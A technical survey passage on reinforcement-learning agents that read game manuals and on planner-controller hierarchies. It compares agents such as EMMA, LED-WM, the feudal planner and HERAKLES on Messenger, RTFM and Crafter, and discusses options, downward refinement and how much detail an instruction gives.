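The researchers' own agent, EMMA (Entity Mapper with Multi-modal Attention), looks up each entity in the manual separately. It turns the entity's symbol into a query $q_e$. For every sentence $z$, it uses a pretrained language model to compute a key $k_z$, for finding the right sentence, and a value $v_z$, for what the sentence contributes. The entity's representation is then

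$$x_e = \sum_z \gamma_z v_z, \qquad \gamma = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{q_e \cdot k_{z_1}}{\sqrt{d}}, \frac{q_e \cdot k_{z_2}}{\sqrt{d}}, \dots\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. EMMA puts $x_e$ in the entity's cell in place of the symbol, and a convolutional network chooses a move from the resulting grid. If the sentence about the mage describes an enemy, the network receives something like "enemy" at that position. It therefore only needs to learn how to behave towards enemies, messages and goals, whichever entity has the role.

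This helped a great deal on unseen games, in which the goal was always an entity that had never been the goal in training, and the message one that had never been the message. EMMA won 85% of these games, both when the entities stood still and when they moved. An adapted version of txt2π, which took in the manual as one long text, won 98% of the training games with stationary entities and 94% of those with moving ones, but only 2.5% and 0.3% of the unseen games. It had learned the entities' roles in training and kept relying on those roles when the manual changed them.

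EMMA also needed a curriculum, since it could learn the games with moving entities only after training on games with still ones. It handled new synonyms fairly well, winning 75% of those games. Deleting one sentence from the manual forced it to infer a role by elimination and reduced its win rate to 33%.

The third and hardest stage has two copies of some entities. One game has a dog, two thieves and two mages. The thief who approaches the agent has the message, while the thief who runs away is an enemy. The mage who runs away is the goal, and the mage who stands still is an enemy. A sixth sentence in the manual describes a fleeing dog that doesn't exist in this game.

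Here EMMA won only 10% of unseen games. The stage is hard because the query in the formula depends only on an entity's symbol. Both mages have the same symbol, so they get the same query and the same $x_e$, a blend of the sentences about the goal and the enemy. The network that chooses moves also receives the last three frames, so it could in principle tell the mages apart by their movement, but it rarely learned to. A version given the correct sentence for each entity won 80%, so the main obstacle was matching sentences to entities, not avoiding enemies on the grid. Expert human players won 84%.

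### Dynalang and agents that track movement

In *Learning to Model the World with Language*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2023) take a different approach to learning from text with their agent, Dynalang. They argue that the connection between a sentence and the best action is often too loose to learn directly. A household robot that hears "I put the bowls away" should move on to the next job if it is cleaning up, but fetch the bowls if it is serving dinner. In both cases, though, the sentence helps the robot predict that the bowls will be in the cabinet.

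Dynalang therefore trains a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next and what reward it will get. At each step, the model takes in one image and one token of text. The policy then trains on sequences that the world model generates. In a simulated home, the agent received hints about where things were and how the bins opened. Dynalang scored higher with more kinds of hints, while R2D2, an agent that learned actions directly from the text, did worse.

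Dynalang also did better than EMMA on the hardest stage of Messenger, but Lin and colleagues measured this on training games. Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, retrained Dynalang with the published code and found that it won almost no unseen games at any stage. They suspect it failed because it has no explicit mechanism for linking a sentence to an entity. The adapted txt2π also lacked such a mechanism and failed in the same way.

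Their own agent, LED-WM, combines a world model with EMMA's kind of attention and adds the entity's movement to the query. For an entity at position $p_i$ and an agent at $p_a$, it computes

$$D_i^t = \frac{p_i^t - p_a^t}{\lVert p_i^t - p_a^t \rVert} \cdot \frac{p_i^t - p_i^{t-1}}{\lVert p_i^t - p_i^{t-1} \rVert}$$

This value is 1 for an entity that moves directly away from the agent and −1 for one that moves directly toward it. If the agent is at (2, 2), a mage that steps from (4, 2) to (5, 2) gets 1, and another that steps from (6, 2) to (5, 2) gets −1. The two mages now have different queries and can match different sentences.

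The table gives win rates on unseen games. CRL, a 2023 method, discourages a network from associating entities with the roles they had in training.

| Agent | Stage 1: still entities | Stage 2: moving entities | Stage 3: identical entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| txt2π, adapted | 2.5% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| EMMA | 85% | 85% | 10% |
| CRL | 88% | 76% | 32% |
| LED-WM | 100% | 52% | 35% |
| EMMA with the correct sentences supplied | 97% | 87% | 80% |
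| Human experts | 98% | 98% | 84% |

Tracking movement helped on stage 3, but LED-WM still lost about two thirds of the games. Its result on stage 2 suggests one reason. In training, that stage always has one entity that chases, one that flees and one that stays still, while the unseen games can have other combinations, such as three chasers. When Nguyen and Lee tested LED-WM on new games with the same combination as in training, it won 97%. The agent had probably learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but fails when conditions change. For example, it never had to handle two sentences that described the same movement, because each training game had only one entity of each type.

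### RTFM in 2026

RTFM also remains hard for agents that learn to use the manual through play. In *Select-to-Act*, Zhang, Koziak and Guo (2026) split the manual into sentences and trained their agent, HRLLI, to select the most relevant sentence every ten moves. A separate network then chooses moves based on that sentence. They compared HRLLI with a planner that had access to the real simulator, with txt2π, and with Reader, an agent that learns a model of the game and searches through possible moves.

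| Agent | One monster, simple language | One monster, natural language | Two monsters, simple language | Two monsters, natural language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| txt2π (100 million steps) | 99% | 50% | 24% | 24% |
| Reader | 99% | 79% | 50% | 24% |
| HRLLI | 99% | 83% | 60% | 30% |
| Planner with the real simulator | 97% | 97% | 83% | 83% |

The settings differ from those of 2019, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. In the table, the two-monster results in natural language are close to the 25% that an agent could get by guessing a weapon and a monster. HRLLI's six-point lead over Reader is small compared with the 53-point gap between HRLLI and the planner.

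Selecting one sentence at a time may be part of the problem, because to defeat the Order of the Forest, the agent needs one sentence to identify the goblin and another to choose the sword. The researchers found that selecting a new sentence at every move made the results worse, as did keeping the same one for forty moves.

(Wang and colleagues, whose argument about semantic mismatch began this discussion, also tested their planner and controller on both RTFM and Messenger.)

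### Language models and the part that is left

A large language model starts with the vocabulary that these agents needed millions of frames to learn. *SmartPlay* (Wu, Tang et al., 2023) tested several models on Messenger without training them on the game. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible score and 1 is the human score, GPT-4 scored 0.90 on the first level and 0.93 on the second, while the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 0.12 and 0.13.

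GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models would probably score higher. The human score came from three players who already knew the game well and played five rounds per level. The researchers didn't report results for the third level, which has the identical entities.

More importantly, Wu and colleagues changed the agent's observations to English descriptions of the grid, such as "airplane 7 steps to your south". They also added advice to the manual to match each object with a description and watch for synonyms. GPT-4 therefore had to recognise that "flying machine" meant the airplane, but it never had to learn that an arbitrary symbol stood for an airplane.

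Language models can also turn written rules into a program that a planner can use. In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), a model writes a simulator of RTFM, and a search algorithm uses it to choose moves. The experiment kept the same manual in every episode and stopped the monsters from moving, so it did not test changing rules or monsters that chase the agent.

Pretraining has thus removed much of the difficulty with synonyms and paraphrases, at least when the observation is already in words. The agent still has to connect those words to an unnamed thing, or tell two otherwise identical things apart by how they behave. The same problem arises in software when a help page refers to "the export button" and the screen shows a row of unlabelled icons. A model that handles images may recognise a common icon, such as the arrow for sharing, from other apps. But if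 a company has drawn its own icon for a function found only in its internal software, the agent may have to press it to find out what it does.

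## Splitting the agent into a planner and a controller

Most agents that played RTFM and Messenger used a single network to interpret the manual and choose the next move. Wang and colleagues split this work between two networks. Their design follows feudal reinforcement learning, an idea Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 1993, in which managers set tasks for workers to carry out. Here the manager is a planner that turns the instruction and the manual into sub-goals, and the worker is a controller that moves the agent.

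### From a name to a position

The planner receives the instruction, the manual, the names of the objects on the grid, and the sub-goals it has already chosen. It outputs the name of one object. To choose it, the network repeatedly compares two pieces of text, with word vectors $x_j$ from one and $y_k$ from the other:

$$\tilde{x}_j = \sum_k \text{softmax}_k(x_j \cdot y_k)\, y_k$$

This is attention again, since $\tilde{x}_j$ averages the words of the second text, giving more weight to those that resemble word $j$. The network then passes on the word and this average, along with their difference and product, so that later layers can use them to measure how well the two agree.

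The planner makes these comparisons along two paths. In the first, it compares the instruction with the manual, then compares the result with the object names. In the second, it does the same with the most recent sub-goal instead of the instruction. The network combines the two results into a score for each object and picks the object with the highest score.

The controller receives the contents of the grid, each cell's distance from the agent, and the x and y coordinates of the current target, but not the instruction or the manual. The system looks up the target's coordinates at every step, so if the target is a goblin that moves from (4, 2) to (4, 3), the coordinates update without the planner doing anything. The controller doesn't have to learn anything new when the rules change, because walking to a sword is the same task whatever the sword can defeat.

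This look-up is easy in RTFM because each cell contains text. An unlabelled export icon has no name to look up, so another part of the system would first have to identify it.

The design rewards the planner when the controller reaches the chosen object, and again when the agent wins the game. It rewards the controller for touching the right objects and penalises it for touching a wrong one. In the experiments, however, the researchers trained the two parts separately. The controller practised reaching a randomly chosen object while avoiding the others and staying alive. Controllers rewarded without having to survive took more risks and won fewer games. The planner learned by imitation, from lists of the objects that an agent had visited in games it won by walking at random.

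### Working backwards from the goblin

In the game against the Order of the Forest, with its fire goblin, poison bat, fanatical sword and arcane hammer, the planner takes two steps:

1. There is no previous sub-goal yet, so it starts from the instruction. The goblin is the only member of the Order on the grid, so the planner outputs "fire goblin".
2. The previous sub-goal is now the fire goblin. According to the manual, fanatical weapons defeat fire monsters, so the planner outputs "fanatical sword".

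The controller carries out the list in reverse, getting the sword first and then the goblin.

A forward planner has to output the sword first. It can't choose the sword without knowing that the target is a fire monster, so it has to identify the goblin internally before naming any monster. A planner that works backwards outputs this intermediate result, so the next step can use it as an input.

Classical planning programs use a formal version of the same idea called goal regression, which *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (2025) applies to finding general solutions for whole families of problems. The program can step back from a set of goals $g$ over an action $a$ if the action makes at least one of the goals true and makes none of them false. The new set of goals is

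$$\text{regr}(g, a) = (g \setminus \text{add}(a)) \cup \text{pre}(a)$$

where $\text{add}(a)$ contains what the action makes true and $\text{pre}(a)$ what it requires. If $g$ is "the goblin is defeated" and $a$ is fighting it with the sword, the new goal is "the agent has the sword". A classical planner needs someone to write out $\text{add}$ and $\text{pre}$ for every action. Wang and colleagues' planner has to infer the equivalent from the sentences of the manual.

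The table gives the share of full RTFM games that each agent won.

| Agent | 6×6 grid | 10×10 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with randomly chosen sub-goals | 12% | 12% |
| txt2π without a curriculum | 23% | not reported |
| txt2π with a curriculum | 55% | 43–55% |
| Forward planner and controller | 43% | 47% |
| Backward planner and controller | 84.2% | 95.7% |
| Controller with perfect sub-goals | about 86% | about 96% |

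The backward planner was so accurate that replacing its sub-goals with perfect ones would hardly have helped. Most of the remaining losses came from the controller, usually when monsters trapped the agent in a corner. The agent won more often on the larger grid because it had more room to escape.

The forward planner's results look like another case of guessing the weapon. With perfect sub-goals, the controller won about 86% and 96% of games. If the planner always chose the right monster but picked one of the two weapons at random, the agent would win half as often, or 43% and 48%, which almost exactly matches its actual win rates.

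Planning backwards isn't easier for every system, though. Ren, Ichter and Majumdar (2024), in *Thinking Forward and Backward*, tested GPT-4o on three kinds of puzzle. They expected backward planning to help when there is a bottleneck near the goal, such as a long hallway leading to a bedroom. Every route to the bedroom must end with the hallway, but there may be many ways to start. GPT-4o planned better in whichever direction needed fewer search steps, but it was worse at planning backwards overall. When it had to write its plans in reverse order, its success rate on a block-stacking puzzle fell from 39.5% to 20.5%.

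The researchers suspect this comes from generating text left to right and from the training data. They got better results by having the model swap the start and the goal, plan forwards, and then reverse the steps. Choosing among plans for both the original and the swapped puzzle raised the success rate on the block puzzle to 48.5%. This method only works if every action can be undone, which is true of stacking blocks but not of defeating a goblin.

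GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may not have this weakness. A language model can write "the target is a fire goblin" in its reasoning before it names the sword, so it can plan forwards with the intermediate result written down. Wang and colleagues' planner had nowhere to write intermediate results, so the advantage it gained from working backwards may be specific to networks that have to output a sub-goal immediately.

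### Two mages again

On stage 2 of Messenger, where the entities move but all look different, the planner and controller won 93% of unseen games, compared with 85% for EMMA after curriculum training. On stage 3, which has two copies of some entities, the planner and controller won only 13%.

The planner makes its choices from the first observation, before anything has moved. It can learn from the manual that the goal is the mage who runs away, but both mages look the same at that point, so it has to guess. If there are two possible messages and two possible goals, it would guess both correctly a quarter of the time. The controller succeeds about 95% of the time with perfect sub-goals, so the agent would win about 24% of games. It won about half as many, so the planner or the match between its choices and the entities probably had other problems too.

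Wang and colleagues argue that stage 3 isn't a suitable test of reading to act, because the manual alone doesn't give enough information to complete the task. This seems too harsh, since the manual describes how each entity moves, and a player can watch for a few turns to see which description fits. Expert humans won 84% of the games by combining the manual with what they observed. The result shows a drawback of planning only once, at the start: the planner commits to a mage before it has the information to tell them apart. It could avoid this by waiting a few moves before choosing, or by choosing again after seeing the mages move.

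### What the researchers changed in the games

Wang and colleagues present their method as more realistic than a curriculum, which requires access to the simulator to build easier versions of the game. Their agent learned without a curriculum, but they also made several changes that helped it.

They added a list of all objects and their positions to the observation. In RTFM this is a small change, since an agent could get the same information by checking each cell. On a phone, producing such a list from a screenshot would be a large part of the task.

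The researchers also weakened monsters while training the controller, so that the agent survived contact with its target. Normally, an agent without the right weapon dies when it reaches a monster, so the controller couldn't have practised reaching one. This change modifies the simulator, even though it isn't a sequence of easier games.

The researchers collected 100,000 random walks that happened to win, using 80,000 to train the planner and the rest to validate it. Nobody had to label the walks by hand, but the method only works in a game that an agent can restart easily and sometimes win by chance. If random walks won 12% of the time, like the controller with random sub-goals, collecting 100,000 wins would take more than 800,000 games, and undirected walking probably wins less often. This is feasible with only two objects to visit, but random tapping would almost never succeed in the seven-tap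 phone task.

For Messenger, the researchers set the order of the sub-goals themselves by giving the planner the instruction "get message then get goal". The planner only had to match the message and goal roles to entities, and working backwards made no difference.

The jump from 23% to 84.2% doesn't measure the effect of splitting the agent, because txt2π learned from wins and losses alone, while the planner trained on the correct objects for tens of thousands of games. A fairer test would give a single network the same list of objects and the same winning sequences. The comparison between the forward and backward planners is more informative, because both used the same controller. The order of the sub-goals made a difference of 41 points on the small grid and 49 on the large one. The planner also had to generalise, since its 80,000 sequences covered only a small part of the more than 2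 million possible sets of rules.

HRLLI, the 2026 agent that selects one sentence of the manual every ten moves, suggests how hard the problem is without these aids. Zhang and colleagues used rewards to train its selector and executor together. The selector learned from the predicted reward over the next ten moves, plus a small bonus when the sentence's embedding resembled those of the states the agent then visited. When the researchers stopped the selector's training from changing the network that represents the state, HRLLI's win rate with two monsters and natural language fell from 30% to 24%, about the level of guessing.

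Zhang and colleagues did not compare HRLLI with the feudal agent. HRLLI trained for 1 million steps, while the feudal controller alone trained for 50 million frames. HRLLI's executor also has a harder task. It receives the embedding of a sentence such as "Fire monsters are defeated by fanatical and shimmering weapons" and has to work out which object on the grid fits, whereas the feudal controller receives the object's coordinates.

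### Sentences as sub-goals

Coordinates are easy to follow and check, since the agent is either in the right cell or not. But many sub-goals that a sentence can express don't correspond to a single position. "The photo is selected" describes a state of the phone, and "put the blue ball behind the red one" can be satisfied in many places on a table.

Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used sentences as the interface between planner and controller in a simulated world where an agent pushes coloured objects. Their system, HAL, trains the controller first. The controller receives an instruction about where objects should be relative to each other, and earns a reward only when its action makes the instruction true. This rarely happens early in training, so the researchers also let the controller learn from accidental successes.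 If it tries to put the red ball behind the blue one and instead pushes the green ball to the left of the cyan one, the system stores that push as a success for the instruction it happened to fulfil.

The planner then chooses instructions for the controller, each lasting five pushes. Its tasks include arranging five balls, with a reward only when ten relations between them hold at once. HAL learned all three tasks of this kind, while an agent without a planner learned two. HIRO and Option-Critic, two earlier methods for training agents with several levels, learned none.

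The controller did much better when it received each instruction as a sentence than as a learned code, which contained the same information but didn't keep the words separate. In one test, every instruction had the word "red" in its first half, where it had never appeared in training. The controller given sentences completed about 20 instructions per episode in training and 8 in the test, while the one given codes completed 7.5 and 0.8. The controller given sentences could apparently combine what it had learned about "red" in the second half of sentences with what it had learned about other colours in the first half.

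In the paper's published NeurIPS (2019) reviews, all three reviewers pointed out that only the controller made use of the structure of language. The planner chose from a fixed list of 80 instructions (240 in the harder version) and treated each as an unrelated option. Jiang and colleagues also tried a planner that generated sentences, which performed about as well as one that chose from a list. One reviewer objected that the environment had to report which statements were true after every push. HIRO and Option-Critic didn't use this information, so some of HAL's lead over them may come from learning from instructions it completed by accident, rather than from using sentences to connect the planner and controller. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot would need other models to supply these descriptions.

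In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals*, Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues (2023) trained a planner and a controller using instructions from people. In a simulated 3D world, an agent had to fetch a golden apple from behind a gate, which opened when the agent put an object of the right colour on a sensor. One person typed instructions in a chat window while another controlled the agent. The controller learned to imitate the person controlling the agent, and the researchers then froze it. The planner learned partly by imitating the person typing instructions and partly from rewards. It issued a new command every eight time steps.

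The planner needed both imitation and rewards. With only one of them, it learned none of the four tasks in the available time. An agent without a planner, trained on the same human data, managed the two easier tasks but not the two in which it had to find the right object among several. The planner also learned to correct the controller. On the harder tasks it often used the command "Drop it", probably because the controller had picked up the wrong object. Wang and colleagues' planner couldn't make such corrections because it made its whole plan before the first move.

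Freezing the controller kept the commands readable. If the planner and controller had both kept learning from rewards, a command like "Drop it" could have taken on a meaning that people wouldn't recognize. But a frozen controller can't learn a skill that is missing from the human data, however well the planner describes it.

Researchers have brought the same interface to robots. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), language sub-goals let people understand and correct what a robot is about to do, but they require reliable grounding and feedback to detect when the robot does something different. A single network can be both the planner and the controller. The survey describes one such model, π0.5, which writes a sub-task such as "pick up the plate" and then generates the movements for it, updating the sub-task less often than the movements.

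### Learned vectors

A planner can also send the controller a vector, a list of numbers whose meaning the two parts learn in training. This requires no vocabulary or human instructions, and it can specify details that are awkward to put into words, such as the exact angle of a gripper. But people can't easily read a sub-goal in this form, so it is harder to tell whether a failure came from the planner's choice of sub-goal or the controller's execution of it.

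*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Its agent uses a 7-billion-parameter language model as the planner and a 2-million-parameter network as the controller. The paper compares this agent with three others. FuN is a feudal agent whose planner outputs learned vectors. BOSS uses a frozen language model to combine skills that it first learned from demonstrations. POAD is a language model that chooses low-level actions directly.

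| Goal | HERAKLES | FuN | BOSS | POAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood (seen in training) | 92% | 73% | 88% | 80% |
| Collect 4 woods (new) | 91% | 8% | 55% | 7% |
| Make a wood pickaxe (seen in training) | 47% | 11% | 37% | 75% |
| Make a wood sword (new) | 40% | 0% | 33% | 0% |

HERAKLES and BOSS, the two agents that pass sentences between levels, did much better on new goals. An agent that already has the skill "collect wood" can collect four pieces by using it four times. But POAD was the best at making a pickaxe, so separating the levels didn't help with every goal. HERAKLES's results also varied a great deal between training runs, with a standard deviation of 37 points for the sword.

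This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interface either, because HERAKLES's planner started with a pretrained language model's knowledge of wood and tools, while FuN used the same model only to encode the goal and had to learn to plan from scratch.

A learned code performed better in a better-controlled comparison by Pang, Yang and colleagues in 2023. Their paper, *Natural Language Instruction-following with Task-related Language Development and Translation*, introduced TALAR, which learns a small artificial language for a task. Each message consists of zeros and ones that represent a relation between objects. In the message [1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0], for example, the first digit means that the relation holds, the next three pick out the first of three objects, and the last three pick out the second. TALAR develops these messages through a game in which one network sees the world before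 and after a change and sends a message, and another uses the message to guess missing words in a human description of the change.

Pang and colleagues then trained one planner to output these messages and another to choose from a list of sentences, as in HAL. Both used the same controller, and the planner with the artificial language learned faster in two environments. The controller had trained on that language, which may have given that planner an advantage. The relations have no names, so a person would have to work out what each one means from examples. TALAR learns the language from a fixed dataset, so it may have no suitable message for an instruction about something new.

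Learned sub-goals can also represent what the agent should see. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) presents LAGO, which uses an instruction to predict the visual features of intermediate states. In two of the three test environments, LAGO did as well with its own predictions as with perfect sub-goals. Such a prediction can guide an agent towards an object that has no name, but the system must first learn which visual features correspond to the words.

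### Sub-goals that the controller can reach

With any of these interfaces, a planner can give the controller an instruction it hasn't learned to carry out. *Topological Necessities* (2026) analyses this problem for controllers trained on recorded behaviour. In training, each sub-goal is a state from later in the same recording, so the controller only learns to reach states that actually followed. If the planner sets a different kind of sub-goal, the controller's training accuracy no longer limits how large its errors can be, and it may fail even if it passed every test on recorded sub-goals.

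HERAKLES addresses this by limiting the planner's choices. Carta and colleagues train a separate network to estimate $C(o, g)$, the probability that the controller can reach goal $g$ given the observation $o$. Each time the planner has to choose, the system includes each goal among its options with probability

$$p_g = \max(C(o, g), \epsilon)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, a goal that the controller reaches 90% of the time would be available in 90% of decisions, and one it has never reached in 5%. Without this minimum, the controller would never practise the goals it is bad at, and their estimates would stay low.

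At first, the planner can rely only on single low-level actions. When the planner finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, the controller trains on it and gradually learns to reach that goal by itself. The planner can then use that goal as one step towards a harder one. The set of possible goals is still fixed in advance, and the researchers' software must supply the planner with a text description of each scene.

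*Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes ORCHID, a method for adjusting both the planner and the controller. The planner turns an instruction into a series of pictures, and the controller moves a robot from one picture to the next. They attempt tasks together, and the system retrains both on the attempts that earn a reward. This therefore gives the planner more examples of states that the controller can reach, and gives the controller more practice with the tasks that the planner has to break down. However, the robot must already succeed at some tasks, because failed attempts don't enter the training data.

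## Checking that each step of a plan leads to the next

A controller can reach its sub-goal and still lose the game. Wang and colleagues trained one version of their controller on RTFM with a reward for touching a target object, whether or not the agent survived. When a monster stood next to the target sword, this controller tended to go straight for the sword, and the monster could move onto the same cell and kill the agent. Controllers that also had to survive tended to wait until the monster moved away.

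The controller without the survival requirement won about 66% of games on the 6×6 grid and 76% on the 10×10 grid. Another controller, rewarded for reaching a pair of objects and staying alive, won about 85% and 96%. This second controller also differed in practising pairs of objects, but the survival requirement probably accounts for most of the improvement, because the controller in the main experiments practised single objects with that requirement and did about as well.

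In these games, the planner had chosen the right object and the controller had reached it, but the controller's state on arrival caused the problem.

### Where a skill can start

Reinforcement learning has a standard description of a skill, called an option. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, use it to work out when an agent can carry out a sequence of skills. An option $o$ has three parts:

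- an initiation set $I_o$, which contains the states where the agent can start the skill
- a policy $\pi_o$, which chooses low-level actions while the skill runs
- a termination condition $\beta_o(s)$, which gives the probability that the skill stops on reaching state $s$

For "get the sword", the policy walks the agent to the sword, and the skill stops when the agent has it. The initiation set contains the states from which the agent can reach the sword alive.

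Suppose a plan consists of two options, $o_1$ and $o_2$, and the agent may begin in any state of a set $Z$. Let $Z_1$ be the image of $Z$ under $o_1$, meaning every state in which the agent might find itself after running $o_1$ from somewhere in $Z$. The agent can be certain of carrying out the plan if and only if

$$Z \subseteq I_{o_1} \quad \text{and} \quad Z_1 \subseteq I_{o_2}$$

A longer plan must pass the same test between each pair of consecutive steps. The image of the latest set must lie entirely inside the next initiation set, so partial overlap isn't enough. If "get the sword" usually leaves the agent in the open but sometimes leaves it trapped in a corner by the bat, then $Z_1$ contains a state from which the agent can't reach the goblin, and the plan fails the test.

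The image can also depend heavily on where the agent started. Konidaris and colleagues give the example of a skill for walking through whichever door the robot is facing. What the robot can do next depends on which room it enters, so they suggest splitting the skill into one option per door.

### From certainty to probability

No plan in the full version of RTFM would pass such a strict test, because the monsters move partly at random. Konidaris and colleagues therefore replace the sets with probability distributions. If $e_j$ means that the agent successfully executes step $j$, the probability of completing a plan of $n$ steps is

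$$P(e_1 \mid Z) \times P(e_2 \mid Z, e_1) \times \dots \times P(e_n \mid Z, e_1, \dots, e_{n-1})$$

where $Z$ is now a distribution over starting states. Each factor is a success rate under the conditions that the earlier steps leave behind, which may differ from the rate when someone tests the step by itself.

For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that a hasty controller and a patient one each get the sword with probability 0.95. Either can then defeat the goblin with probability 0.9 if the bat is far away and 0.2 if it is adjacent. When the hasty controller gets the sword, it is next to the bat half the time, so it completes the plan with probability $0.95 \times (0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2)$, or about 0.52. The patient one is next to the bat only a tenth of the time, which gives about 0.79. A test of "get the sword" alone would give both controllers the same score.

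### When an abstract plan has no concrete version

Planning researchers met the same problem in programs that first solve a simplified version of a task and then add the details. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) names the condition under which this is safe. A hierarchy has this property if, whenever a task has a concrete solution, the planner can turn every abstract solution into a concrete one without going back to choose a different abstract plan.

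*Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, a longer treatment by Bacchus and Yang, gives the example of a robot that moves between two rooms. The abstract version of the task ignores whether the door is open, so the abstract plan is to go from Room 1 to Room 2. To make the plan concrete, the planner inserts "open the door" before the move. This always works because the robot can always open the door.

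Now suppose the door is locked, the key is in Room 2, and there is a longer route through a third room. The task still has a solution, but the planner can't refine the plan to go directly through the door. It has to discard that plan and find the longer route. The abstraction dropped a condition that the robot can't always satisfy later.

Bacchus and Yang report that the property often fails in practice, and they calculate the effect on search. Suppose each plan has $B$ possible refinements at the next level down, each of which can be refined further with probability $p$. On average, $pB$ of them can then be refined further. If $B = 4$ and $p = 0.2$, this number is 0.8, and after five levels the average number of plans that can still be refined falls to about 0.33. The planner will usually search the hierarchy without success and still have to solve the concrete problem. In experiments with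 two planning programs, abstraction sped up the search only when most abstract plans were refinable, and sometimes slowed it down when they weren't.

They also devised a check that a program can run before it plans anything. For each pair of actions that might be consecutive in an abstract plan, the program searches for a short sequence of more detailed actions that connects them without disturbing anything the abstract plan relies on. If every pair passes, the hierarchy has the property. If a pair fails, the hierarchy may still have the property, because a longer connecting sequence might exist.

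For physical tasks, the missing conditions are often geometric. *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, by Srivastava, Russell and Pinto, describes a robot that empties a dishwasher. The robot's model records the position of each dish but not its exact shape or the shape of the robot's arm. The best plan in this model may tell the robot to pick up a plate when a spatula blocks every possible grasp. Adding a probability that the grasp fails doesn't solve the problem, because someone must first work out what could happen in each failure. Without shapes and arm movements in the model, the possibilities include every way that broken dishes could scatter across the kitchen.

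### Choices that belong to the agent

The strict test treats all possible end states of a skill alike, but the agent can choose some of them. For example, a robot can pick up a block from the left or the right, and its choice determines which side of the block stays free. Only one of these grasps has to suit the next step.

*Angelic Semantics for High-Level Actions* (Marthi, Russell and Wolfe, 2007) defines an abstract step by the set of states that the agent can reach through some way of carrying it out. The uncertainty about which way will be used is "angelic" because the agent will resolve it in its own favour. When the environment makes the choice, the uncertainty is "demonic", and a plan that must always succeed has to work for every outcome.

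If $R$ is the set of states that a whole plan can reach in the angelic sense and $G$ is the set of goal states, some concrete version of the plan succeeds when $R \cap G$ is not empty. Computing $R$ exactly may be hard, so a planner can work with a smaller set $R^-$ and a larger set $R^+$:

$$R^- \subseteq R \subseteq R^+$$

If $R^-$ contains a goal state, the plan has a concrete version that works. If $R^+$ contains none, the planner can discard the plan without examining its details. This restores downward refinement for the plans the planner accepts, provided the step descriptions are correct.

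"Get the sword" involves both kinds of uncertainty. The agent chooses its route and when to move, but not where the bat goes. The hasty controller could have waited, but its reward gave it no reason to.

### What the words for a step leave out

"Get the sword" specifies only one change, but the next step also depends on whether the agent is alive, where the bat is, and whether there is a clear path to the goblin. A person takes these conditions for granted, since nobody would count it as a success if the agent reached the sword and died there. But a reward for touching the sword doesn't take these conditions into account.

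Konidaris and colleagues' mathematics shows when leaving things out is safe. Many skills change a few variables and leave the rest alone, so the image has the form

$$\text{Im}(X, o) = \text{Effect}(o) \cap \text{Remainder}(X, o)$$

Here $\text{Effect}(o)$ describes the new values of the variables that the skill changes, and $\text{Remainder}(X, o)$ keeps what was true of the others in the starting set $X$. When a robot picks up a bottle, an open cupboard door stays open, so the planner can carry that fact forward without anyone mentioning it. But in RTFM, the bat moves while the agent walks, so a position that is safe at the start of the step may not be safe at the end.

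A short phrase can also safely leave out a condition that matters only within the step. In *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a shoe-cleaning task in which a robot must pick up a rag, soak it and wipe the shoes. They combine these steps into "clean one shoe", which doesn't mention holding or soaking the rag. The agent that carries out the combined step must still hold and soak the rag, but the planner no longer has to track those conditions.

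### Choosing the level of detail

People often add a missing condition when it matters. Between telling the trainee to grab a pallet and to tilt back a little, the forklift operator said, "Make sure your forks are centered." Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues call this a mid-level command in *Grounding Natural Language Instructions to Semantic Goal Representations for Abstraction and Generalization* (2017). The command describes the state the forklift should be in before it lifts anything, which "grab a pallet" leaves the driver to work out.

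*Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities* (Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that moves blocks between coloured rooms and plans through a hierarchy of sub-tasks. Each sub-task has its own goal and a description of the world that includes only what is relevant to it. For each command, a neural network infers the level of the hierarchy and the goal. It might translate "take the block to the blue room" into a test of whether the block is in a blue room, and another module then finds which room that is. The planner compares sub-goals before working out the movements for them, so it doesn't have to search through every possible movement. This let the robot respond within a second on most tasks. But people had supplied the hierarchy, so they had already decided which conditions the planner should consider at each level.

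An agent also has to recognise whether a command names a goal, such as "go to the red room", or movements, such as "go up three spaces", because only a goal leaves it free to make a new plan when the environment changes. Karamcheti, Williams and colleagues draw this distinction in *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs*. Their best system interpreted 94.7% of commands correctly, compared with 80.0% for an earlier one. The improvement came from movement commands in combinations it hadn't seen in training, where it scored 97% and the earlier system scored 0%. It was slightly worse at interpreting goals.

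Huang and colleagues varied the level of detail across 20 simulated household tasks. They measured each instruction by its width, the largest number of facts that an agent must keep track of at once to carry it out. For cleaning two shoes, the width grows as follows:

| Stage | Facts to track | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the rag | distance to the rag | 1 |
| Carry the rag to the sink | holding the rag, distance to the sink | 2 |
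| Soak the rag | holding the rag, at the sink, tap on | 3 |
| Go to the second shoe | holding the rag, rag soaked, first shoe clean, distance to the shoe | 4 |

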